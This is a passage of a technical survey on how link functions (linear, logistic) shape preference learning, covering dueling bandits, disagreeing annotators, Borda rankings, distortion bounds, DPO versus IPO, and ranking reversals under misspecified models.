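In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option per round and receives a numerical reward. Ailon and colleagues used the linear link to apply algorithms for this problem to dueling bandits. Suppose the left option has utility u_x and a bandit algorithm picks the right option, with utility u_y. The algorithm receives a reward of 1 if its option wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected reward is

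1/2 + (u_y − u_x)/2.

If u_x stays fixed, this is an ordinary bandit problem in which every utility has been halved and shifted by the same amount. If the left option is instead drawn at random from a fixed list, the list's average utility replaces u_x. In both cases, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling, lost reward is proportional to lost utility, so an option whose utility is 0.1 below the best always has an expected reward 0.05 below the best.

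A logistic link would break this proportionality, but it would preserve the order of the options if their utilities were fixed. Ailon and colleagues allow utilities to vary from round to round, in which case the order could also change, as it does for policies A and B.

Ailon and colleagues built three algorithms on this idea:

- Doubler works in rounds of doubling length. The left option comes at random from the options that the bandit algorithm chose in the previous round, and the algorithm chooses the right option.
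- MultiSBM keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each option. The left option's algorithm chooses the right option, which then becomes the left option in the next comparison.
- Sparring uses two bandit algorithms, one for each side. The winner's algorithm receives 1 and the loser's receives 0.

Regret here is the gap between the best option's utility and the average utility of the two options shown. With UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favours options whose rewards could plausibly be high, Doubler's regret after T comparisons grows as (log T)². MultiSBM's grows as log T, and for large T its bound matches UCB's bound in the ordinary bandit problem. Sparring had no such guarantee, because the rewards each of its two algorithms receives depend on the other's changing choices.

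The experiments used six options, five sets of utilities and up to 32,000 comparisons, with results averaged over 400 runs. Simulated users followed a linear link, a logistic link with β = 1, or a ratio link, under which the first option wins with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Sparring had the lowest regret in every setting, including one based on win rates measured on a working search engine. MultiSBM often came second, ahead of two existing dueling-bandit methods.

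The success under the logistic link is weaker evidence of robustness to curvature than it appears, because the logistic users' choices were almost linear in utility. Over utilities between 0 and 1, the logistic curve stays within 0.7 percentage points of a straight line with a slope of 0.231. The mismatched slopes noted earlier also made the logistic users much noisier than the linear ones, and their win probabilities never exceeded 0.731. Using β = 10 on the same utilities would have tested robustness to curvature better.

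*Dueling Bandits* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) later reduced Doubler's regret to the order of log T by fixing the left option at the best one identified so far. It also nearly halved the leading constant for MultiSBM by passing each result to both options' algorithms. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) used the linear link when utilities can change arbitrarily between rounds. Since each result is an unbiased measurement of the current utility difference, the method does not need utilities to stay the same long enough to estimate a win rate.

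### Annotators who disagree

The same numbers can apply to a population of annotators. Suppose every annotator gives answer A a utility of 1, while 20 per cent give answer B a utility of 12 and the rest give it 0. The average utility is again 1 for A and 2.4 for B, but under the logistic link with β = 1, B wins only 41.5 per cent of votes.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly helps the majority but greatly harms the students who need the money.

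If each annotator votes once and anonymously, no method can reliably recover the average. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.34 units would also give B 41.5 per cent of the votes. Both populations would produce the same votes, although B has the higher average utility in one and A in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result for annotators who never err, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any continuous link. The extension is consistent with the averaging property of the linear link because it sets no limit on utilities, and a link confined between 0 and 1 cannot stay linear over an unlimited range.

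A mixture of logistic choosers is also not a logistic chooser. Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. With β = 1, A beats B in 69 per cent of votes, and B beats C equally often. A single logistic link would require A to beat C in 83 per cent of votes, but it does so in only 74 per cent. A mixture of linear choosers with a common slope is still linear. With c = 1/8, A beats B in 62.5 per cent of votes, B beats C equally often, and A beats C in 75 per cent, exactly as if every annotator had the average utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

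The obstacle is anonymity as much as curvature. With many answers from each annotator, a learner could fit a logistic model for each person and average the results. Shirali and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that needs only pairs of answers from the same person. It uses the approximation

average win rate ≈ F(mean Δ) + ½ F″(mean Δ) × variance of Δ,

where F″ is the second derivative of the link and the paired answers are used to estimate the variance. In the mixed population above, the approximation gives 0.686 for A against B, close to the true 0.690. Ignoring the variance gives 0.731. The correction works only when annotators' differences are fairly similar, however. For the population in which a fifth of annotators value B at 12, it gives a win rate of −0.30.

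### Why a logistic fit ranks by Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators differ, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices ranks options by Borda score if all pairs are equally likely to appear. An option's Borda score is its average probability of beating an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution. The result holds because the logistic fit matches each option's expected wins to its observed wins, so the Borda score of option a equals the average of F(û_a − û_b) over all opponents b, where û denotes fitted utility and F is the logistic function. This average rises with û_a, so an option with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted utility.

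Replacing the logistic fit with ordinary least squares under a linear link would not change the ranking when all pairs are equally frequent, because both methods rank options by Borda score. Whether that ranking matches average utility depends on how annotators choose. If their choices follow a linear link with a common slope c, an option's Borda score equals 1/2 plus c times the gap between its average utility and its opponents' average utility, so Borda scores and average utilities give the same order. Shirali and colleagues note that IPO, a language-model training method, uses the average win rate directly as its objective.

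When annotators differ, average utility and Borda score rank options in the same order if annotators' deviations from each option's average utility are independent and follow the same reasonable distribution for every option. The two orders can differ when some options are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options labelled from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its label for every annotator. From 0.8 upwards, it was twice the label for half the annotators and zero for the rest, so the average still equalled the label. The option labelled 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of the option labelled 0.45. Standard preference learning produced utilities that closely followed the Borda scores.

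Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of annotators judging summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, at 1 compared with 1.33 for the others, yet under the logistic link they get 50.3 per cent of votes against each alternative.

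Borda rankings can also depend on which options the developer includes in the comparisons. In another of their examples, one group gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and a second group of equal size gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda score when the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the sampled opponents, but the first answer overtakes it when that share rises to 4 per cent. More data would not prevent this reversal. If both groups followed the same unclipped linear link, changing the opponents would shift every Borda score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

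### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. They confine utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and assume that each user follows a logistic link with the same β. With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

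(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10. It approaches 1 as β falls to zero, because the logistic curve becomes nearly straight over the range of utilities.

The formula is the slope of the link at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1. To see why this ratio matters, suppose that β = 5 and that 2.5 per cent of users give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining users give that answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The two groups' preferences cancel, so the votes on every pair of answers split 50–50. The first answer has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others just under 0.01, a ratio of 2.53. Since the votes are the same for every answer, a learner can only guess which one is best.

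Nash learning achieves this lower limit. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. The proof rests on one inequality. For a user with utilities u and v, the logistic win probability satisfies

F(u − v) − 1/2 ≤ s₀u − s₁v,

where s₀ is the slope at zero and s₁ is the average slope between 0 and 1. Unlike F, the right-hand side is linear, so it can be averaged over users. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, so s₀ times its own average is at least s₁ times the best average. Its distortion is therefore at most s₀/s₁. Under an unclipped linear link the two slopes are equal, and the distortion is 1.

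Standard reward modelling does worse. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, which is twice the lowest possible, and at most about β²/4 when the policy is free to choose any answer. Chatbot developers usually keep the new policy close to the original model. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or even be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison are not sampled independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this affects public chatbot leaderboards, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes and show new and highly ranked models more often.

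These are worst cases. Rescaling the utilities of A and B from 0–12 to 0–1 turns β = 1 into β = 12, for which Nash learning's limit is 6. Nash learning would choose A, although B's average utility is 2.4 times as high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a newer method that uses information about users to give different people different answers. It achieves the same distortion limit within every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. The limit approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

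### Whose utilities count, and by how much?

Averaging utilities makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing for everyone. Comparisons cannot establish this, because they measure each person's utilities only in units of that person's noise. If annotator i has slope cᵢ, the population's win rate under the linear link is

1/2 + E[cᵢΔᵢ],

so people with steeper slopes count for more. In the population of A and B, B wins if everyone has the same slope. If the 80 per cent who prefer A had slopes more than 2.75 times as steep as the others', A would win. The steeper slope might reflect stronger feelings, but it might also mean that those annotators read the answers more carefully.

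One reply is that the difficulty affects any attempt to maximise average utility, whatever link people follow. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to recover the population's average utility from logistic choosers, and also needs a common unit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defends weighted sums of utilities by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't justify the ones that annotators' slopes produce.

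Another reply is to put everyone's preferences on a common scale before averaging. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates each stakeholder's preferences separately, scales each person's weight vector to the same length, and then averages the vectors. This prevents careful respondents from counting for more, though the choice of scale is a value judgement. It also requires knowing who gave each answer, so it can't be used with anonymous votes.

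Maximising average utility is one possible goal, and maximising the product of utilities, known as Nash welfare, is another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the annotators 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first response has the higher product. Comparisons alone do not provide enough information to use the product rule. With two annotators, the products are 4 and 3. If 10 is added to all the utilities of the annotator who prefers the first response, that annotator's choices stay the same, but the products become 24 and 33, so the second response now ranks higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid such reversals. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

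There is also a case against giving strong preferences their full weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the logistic link's flattening may sometimes be useful. Annotators may also exaggerate a mild preference by never choosing the option they like less. If everyone who mildly prefers A did this, B's win rate under the link with c = 1/24 would fall from 55.8 to 19.2 per cent, even though nobody's utilities had changed.

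## Does training a language model with a squared loss assume a linear link?

Training with a squared loss does not by itself assume a linear link. A link function is a claim about how people choose, while a loss function is a rule for fitting a model to their choices, and the same loss can be used with many links. The distinction is easy to miss in two popular methods for training chatbots because each is written as a single formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a logistic loss, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss. IPO maximises a model's average win rate, which is a meaningful goal under any link, but that goal matches average utility in general only if the link is linear.

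### One loss, many links

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time. Let y be 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins. A learner that predicts a probability p and pays the squared loss (y − p)² has an expected loss of

0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.8. The learner can then turn 0.8 into a utility difference with any link it likes. Fitting F(Δ) to the labels by least squares therefore works for a logistic F as well as for a linear one.

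The situation changes if the learner applies the loss to a difference in scores without first converting it to a probability. Let v be the winner's score minus the loser's, and let the loss be (v − 1)². If A beats B with probability p, the difference between A's score and B's that minimizes the expected loss is 2p − 1. With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−v)), it is log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.8, these are 0.6 and 1.39. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that the squared loss recovers true rewards if people choose the first answer with probability 1/2 + Δ/2. This is the linear link with c = 1/2, which they call less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model. The assumption matters only to someone who wants to interpret the fitted scores as utilities.

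A link can be derived from a loss in more than one way. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) defines the implied choice probability as exp(−loss). The logistic loss then gives the logistic link, but the squared loss gives exp(−(v − 1)²). When two answers are equally good (v = 0), each would win with probability 0.37. The two probabilities should sum to 1, so the squared loss does not give a linear link, or any valid link, under this definition.

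The logistic loss can also serve purely as a ranking device. A developer who cares only about order would like to minimise the number of pairs ranked wrongly, but that count changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly. They need a smooth substitute f(v). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and IPO as two choices of f from a large family. The expected loss for A against B is

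p f(v) + (1 − p) f(−v),

and its slope at v = 0 is (2p − 1)f′(0). If f is convex and falls at zero, the minimum lies at a positive v whenever p exceeds one half. The logistic and squared losses both meet this condition, so both favour the majority choice whatever link people follow.

In that argument, the learner can set the score difference for each pair separately, which a model with one score per answer cannot always do. Mohri and Zhong also point out that a loss close to the minimum does not guarantee a correct ranking, because if a neural network must give two near-identical answers almost the same score, ranking them wrongly barely raises the loss.

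### Where the logistic link enters DPO

The standard method for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers fit a reward model r to human comparisons, then train the chatbot to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do both in one step. Let q(y) be the probability that the new model gives answer y to a prompt, and q₀(y) the probability under the reference model. Their derivation runs as follows:

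1. The aim is to maximise the average of r(y) minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q₀, which is the average of log(q(y)/q₀(y)) over the new model's answers. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty.
2. The best model is q(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = τ log(q(y)/q₀(y)) + τ log Z.
4. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The reward difference is Δ = τz, where z = log(q(y₁)/q₀(y₁)) − log(q(y₂)/q₀(y₂)).
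5. Under the logistic link with β = 1, the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−τz)). Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, log(1 + exp(−τz)), with the winner as the first answer.

Only step 5 involves an assumption about how people choose. We could equally use the linear link there, so that the first answer wins with probability 1/2 + cτz. Least squares would then minimise (1/2 − cτz)² for each winner, which is proportional to (z − 1/(2cτ))². With c = 1, this is IPO's loss. Someone who believed in the linear link could therefore derive IPO from it, although IPO was originally derived differently.

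DPO and RLHF are equivalent even if people's preferences don't follow the logistic link. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted by logistic loss, as long as the fitted rewards are finite. Both methods therefore have the same error if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

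We also can't tell from the trained model which account of the annotators was right. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) treats that as an empirical question, separate from the algorithm. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and annotators' votes between them split evenly. DPO leaves the model at 80–20. This matches the annotators' ideal if they judge how often they would like to see each answer relative to how often the reference model gives it, in the way DPO's formula describes. But if they choose each answer simply in proportion to how often they would like to see it, their ideal is 50–50.

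### From log-odds to the win rate

Azar and colleagues start from the choice probabilities and leave the reward out. Let P(y beats y′) be the probability that people prefer y to y′, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases. Their objective is to maximise

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − τ × divergence from the reference model,

where y comes from the new model and y′ from a fixed distribution of opponents. For each answer, let g(y) be the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over opponents. The objective now has the same form as in step 1 with g in place of r, so the best model is proportional to q₀(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

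If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds with β = 1, then Ψ(P(y beats y′)) = r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents gives g(y) = r(y) minus a constant. The constant doesn't affect which model is best, so the best model is the one that both RLHF and DPO target.

If Ψ is the identity, which leaves the probability unchanged, g(y) is the answer's average win rate, or Borda score, and this is IPO's target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary RLHF with this win rate as the reward. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) presents IPO as a way to drop the Bradley–Terry assumption.

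To turn the target into a loss, note that the best model satisfies

z = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))/τ.

The win rates are unknown, and each label records only one result. Azar and colleagues prove that single results are enough if the two answers are independent draws from the opponents' distribution. Since z is one answer's term minus the other's, a least-squares fit averages each answer's results over its opponents. The resulting loss is (z − 1/(2τ))², where z is the winner's term minus the loser's.

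When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the log-odds objective and DPO's loss can favour different answers. Azar and colleagues give an example with four answers, A to D. D beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time. A beats B 99 per cent of the time but loses to C 75 per cent of the time, and B beats C 75 per cent of the time. They report that with τ = 0.1, IPO picked D and DPO picked A, and they attribute DPO's choice to A's lopsided win rate against B.

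That explanation looks incomplete. Against evenly mixed opponents, D has a higher average win rate than A (0.69 to 0.50) and higher average log-odds (0.82 to 0.60). Minimising DPO's loss also ranks D above A if all pairs are equally common, because a logistic fit then ranks answers by win rate. DPO's reported choice may reflect the pairs sampled or the length of training. If A beat B 99.9 per cent of the time, A would have the higher average log-odds, at 1.18, but minimising DPO's loss would still rank D above A.

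### When does the win rate measure utility?

If the link F is linear and no utility difference passes the cut-off, an answer's win rate rises by c for each extra unit of utility, as with Borda scores earlier. IPO then maximises c times average utility minus τ times the divergence, so it finds the same model as utility maximisation with a divergence penalty of τ/c.

The converse also holds if the win rate must be an increasing linear function of utility for every possible set of opponents. If all the opponents are copies of one answer b, the win rate of y is F(u(y) − u(b)), which is linear in u(y) only if F is linear over the range of differences that occur. For a particular set of opponents, the win rate can be linear even when F is not. If a judge never errs and the opponents' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the win rate equals utility even though the link is a step function.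 For example, an answer of utility 0.7 beats 70 per cent of the opponents.

With a non-linear link, IPO still maximises the win rate, but this is no longer the same as maximising utility. If everyone agrees on the utilities, the better answer to a prompt still has the higher win rate, and the two goals conflict only over trade-offs, such as those between prompts. Suppose choices follow a logistic link with β = 1 and every opponent has a utility of 0. Raising the utility of the chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 on one prompt adds 23 percentage points to its win rate on that prompt. Raising it from 4 to 8 on another prompt adds less than 2 points. A developer who could make only one of these changes would choose the first to maximise the win rate and the second to maximise utility.

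### An answer that always wins

Azar and colleagues designed IPO mainly for cases in which one answer wins every comparison. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and people always prefer A. The log-odds of A being preferred are then infinite, just as the logistic estimate is after a run of straight wins. The penalty for always giving A is only τ log 2, so DPO's optimum is to give A every time for any finite τ.

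Under the identity, A's win rate is 3/4 and B's is 1/4, because half of each one's opponents are copies of itself. The best model outputs A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/(2τ))). This is 0.993 for τ = 0.1, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.51 for τ = 10, so the penalty works as intended.

In small samples, one answer often wins every comparison. If people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, A will win three comparisons out of three about half the time. In one simulation, Azar and colleagues compared each pair among three answers once, and one answer won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy gave that answer almost every time at every τ they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the reference model when τ was large. They suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward models are regularised and never reach the infinite rewards needed to fit such data exactly.

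This is a good reason to avoid unbounded log-odds, but it doesn't support the linear link. Any transform that stays finite at a probability of 1, including the nonlinear p², would keep the penalty effective. The linear link makes perfect records more common, because an answer whose lead passes the cut-off always wins, and the log-odds transform would make that lead infinite. Under a logistic link with finite utilities, perfect records come only from too few comparisons.

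Tang and colleagues explain that during training, DPO keeps pushing the winner up with ever smaller steps, while IPO pushes it back down once z passes the target. Near the reference model, though, the two losses behave similarly. With v = τz, DPO's loss is approximately (v − 2)²/8 plus a constant, which is a squared loss with a target of v = 2. IPO's target is v = 1/2. The targets differ by a factor of four, which is the ratio of the links' slopes at zero (1 for the linear link that yields IPO's loss and 1/4 for the logistic link). Comparing DPO and IPO at the same τ therefore has the same slope mismatch as earlier comparisons of the links.

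### What IPO's target leaves open

IPO's target is measured from the reference model, so a model can reach it without making the preferred answer the more likely one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. If the reference model gives the rejected answer 100 times as often as the preferred one and τ = 0.2, a model that hits the target exactly still gives the rejected answer about 8 times as often, so its probabilities would be misleading if read as a ranking.

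The loss also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the compared answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of both DPO and IPO. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, but the data include only comparisons between A and B, and A always wins. With τ = 0.5, the IPO loss is lowest when A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 for A, B and C achieve that, but so do 0.027, 0.010 and 0.963, which put nearly all the probability on C, an answer that nobody has judged.

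### Does the squared loss work better in practice?

In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Agarwal and colleagues compared the two losses, each with and without the reference model in the formula. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise articles, using a standard dataset of human preferences between summaries, and tuned the penalty over three values. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger language model, to judge the summaries against those of the starting model.

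At first, both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate. The logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared versions stayed near their peak. By the end of training, the average size of z was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. Both losses had also lowered the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected summaries, but the logistic loss lowered them far more.

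The researchers credit the squared loss's curvature, meaning how fast its slope changes. They prove a bound on the distance between the trained model and the loss's target, and the bound gets worse as curvature falls. The squared loss has a constant curvature of 2. The logistic loss has a curvature of p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability for the observed winner. That curvature had dropped to 0.00066 by the end of DPO's training.

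The experiment tested whether training stayed stable, with a language model as the judge. It did not test which link better predicted people's choices, so it provides almost no evidence about human noise. Human noise matters to the theory only through the assumption that some model in the class can match the loss's ideal score difference for every pair. For the squared loss, this requires choice probabilities to be linear in score differences. Agarwal and colleagues identify this as the assumption most likely to fail, but still recommend the squared loss because of its curvature.

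The practical advantage of the squared loss may also depend on tuning. Tang and colleagues trained models on human preferences between summaries with six different losses, over a wide range of penalties and up to 20,000 steps. Peak quality, as judged by a preference model with 11 billion parameters, was similar for all six. The losses also performed about equally in a test on 2,000 summaries with the language model PaLM-2 as judge, and the choice of penalty mattered more than the choice of loss. These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who followed each loss past its peak, while Tang and colleagues compared the losses near their best. A developer who stops training before quality declines may therefore gain little from the squared loss.

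Mohri and Zhong report a larger gap on a stricter test, which required the preferred answer's score to exceed the other answer's by a fixed margin. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, accuracy was 71.6 per cent with DPO's loss, 94.5 per cent with IPO's and 99.7 per cent with a cubic loss. They attribute this order to how steeply each loss penalises pairs that miss the margin. If annotators often disagree about close pairs, even a perfect model of their noise could not predict 99.7 per cent of their answers, so a higher score on this test does not indicate a more realistic link.

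## What does a model learn when its link is wrong?

As comparisons accumulate, a model with the wrong link converges to the utilities whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones on the pairs that people compared. These utilities often rank the options correctly, but they can put a worse option first even when they match every observed choice frequency exactly.

### The closest available model

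Let P be the true probability of a choice and Q the probability that a candidate model gives it. With unlimited data, the candidate's average log-likelihood is

E[log Q] = E[log P] − D(P‖Q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidate from the truth. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so maximising the likelihood means minimising D. If the assumed family of models includes the truth, the minimum is zero and the learner finds it. Otherwise the learner finds the nearest member of the family.

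Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the estimate from a wrong model has a well-defined limit, which may or may not equal the quantity the researcher wants. He also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and gave more general ones. Correcting the standard errors does not change the estimate, however. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, sees little justification for "robust" standard errors in models of choice, because a wrong model usually makes the estimates inconsistent, and the corrected error bars then describe the spread around the wrong value.

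For pairwise comparisons, the earlier result by Pukdee and colleagues on the logistic loss reads in full

L(û) = C + Z Σ w(a, b) D(P(a beats b) ‖ F(û_a − û_b)),

where û denotes the fitted utilities, F is the logistic link, and w(a, b) is the share of comparisons that involve a and b. C and Z do not depend on û. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, every divergence can be zero at once and the weights do not affect the answer. When it fails, the learner has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and the weights set the terms of the trade. A pair that nobody compares has a weight of zero, so the prediction for it depends entirely on the assumed link.

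Pukdee and colleagues also give an exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. Let N(a, b) be how often the data record a as the winner and b as the loser. The model holds if and only if some positive function h satisfies

N(a, b)/N(b, a) = h(a)/h(b)

for every pair compared, in which case log h is the utility. As described earlier, this happens automatically when winners and losers come from two independent sources. The converse is weaker. If the model holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers would have the same choice probabilities, but the actual data need not be independent. Pukdee and colleagues therefore treat strong dependence as a warning sign. It can arise when a developer creates each preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

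One simulation used choice probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model could reproduce, but the utilities of the closest Bradley–Terry model were known. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the estimated utilities fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did when the model was correct. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the correct model. Stable utility estimates are therefore not evidence that the link is right. To check the link, a developer would have to compare predicted and observed win rates for each pair.

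Which fit is closest also depends on how we measure distance. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores for chatbot leaderboards by a least-squares fit to the log-odds. This fit agrees with maximum likelihood if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but not in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in two groups. If we weight answers by how often the base model gives them, the average log-odds favour the first group by 0.32, mainly because one of its answers beats one rival 98 per cent of the time. But the first group wins only 48.4 per cent of comparisons between the groups, and the maximum likelihood fit gives it the lower average reward.

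### Two exact reversals

Suppose people follow a linear link with c = 1, and four options have utilities of 0 for C, 0.23 for D, 0.45 for B and 0.46 for A. People compare only three pairs, and the learner fits a logistic link with β = 1.

| Pair | True gap | Better option wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.45 | 95% | 2.94 |
| D against C | 0.23 | 73% | 0.99 |
| A against D | 0.23 | 73% | 0.99 |

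With C's utility fixed at zero, the fit gives B a utility of 2.94 and A 1.99, although A is better. It predicts that B would beat A 72 per cent of the time, but B would actually win 49 per cent.

More data on these pairs would never reveal the mistake. The comparisons form no closed loop, so the learner can set each gap separately and match all three win rates exactly, which makes every divergence in the formula above zero. The error appears only when the learner adds the gap between C and D to the gap between D and A.

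The opposite mismatch can also reverse the order. Suppose people follow a logistic link with β = 1, but the learner fits a linear link with c = 1. The utilities are 0 for C, 1.2 for D, 2.4 for B and 3 for A.

| Pair | True gap | Better option wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 3.0 | 95.3% | 0.453 |
| D against C | 1.2 | 76.9% | 0.269 |
| B against D | 1.2 | 76.9% | 0.269 |

The fit gives A a utility of 0.453 and B a utility of 0.537. In truth, A would beat B 65 per cent of the time, but the fitted model predicts that B would win 58 per cent of the time. A different slope would not help, because it would rescale all the gaps equally.

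The errors in the two examples favour different options. If people's choices follow the link F but the learner assumes G, the learner fits a true gap Δ as m(Δ) = G⁻¹(F(Δ)). When the truth is linear and the fit logistic, m curves upwards for positive gaps, so one large gap is fitted as larger than two small gaps with the same true total. This favours an option that people compared directly with a much weaker one. When the truth is logistic and the fit linear, m curves downwards for positive gaps, which favours an option linked to the weak one through intermediate opponents.

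The errors can be much larger than the 0.01 difference between A and B in the first example. If A's utility were 0.5, the most that the linear link allows above C without clipping, and D were halfway between A and C, A would beat B 55 per cent of the time. But the logistic fit would give A a utility of only 2.20, compared with 2.94 for B.

Direct comparisons of A with B correct the order only if they outweigh the other evidence. In the original example, suppose people compare A and B as often as each of the other three pairs. The four comparisons form a loop whose log-odds do not sum to zero, so no logistic model fits them all. The closest one still ranks B above A and predicts that B wins 52 per cent of their comparisons. People would have to compare A and B about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs for the model to rank them correctly.

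These examples use exact probabilities to isolate the effect of the link. The effect also appears in training. In simulations by Zhang and Ying, most methods that assumed a logistic link did significantly worse when the true link was linear. Xing shows that uneven attention can also produce reversals, even if the link is logistic for every pair.

### When the order survives

Comparing all six pairs equally often would have prevented both reversals. If everyone agrees on the utilities, a better option has a higher chance of beating any given opponent, whatever the link. It therefore has a higher average win rate if all options face the same mix of opponents. In the first example, A would win 73.3 per cent of its comparisons and B 72.0 per cent. As explained earlier, logistic and least-squares fits to balanced data both rank options by this average, so they give the right order.

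*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* states the result for any distribution of options, as long as both members of each pair are drawn from that distribution independently. A developer can therefore sample common answers more often than rare ones, and the order is still guaranteed. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer deliberately pairs answers of similar strength.

When people compare trajectories or answers described by features, balance across every pair is impractical, since most pairs never appear. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, give a different guarantee. Let x be the difference in features between two options and r the true weights, so that Δ = r·x. Even with the wrong link, the fitted weights converge to a multiple of r under three conditions:

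- The loss is a convex function of the predicted difference, as the logistic and squared losses are.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For any other weights b, the average of b·x among comparisons with the same r·x is a linear function of r·x.

The third condition holds if x has a normal distribution, or any other distribution whose contours are ellipses around its mean. The reason it matters is visible in a short argument:

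1. Choices depend on x only through r·x. Among comparisons with the same r·x, any variation in b·x is therefore useless for predicting who wins.
2. Because the loss is convex, replacing b·x with its average over those comparisons cannot raise the expected loss.
3. By the third condition, that average is a multiple of r·x. (There is no constant term if swapping the two options is equally likely.) So some multiple of r predicts at least as well as b.

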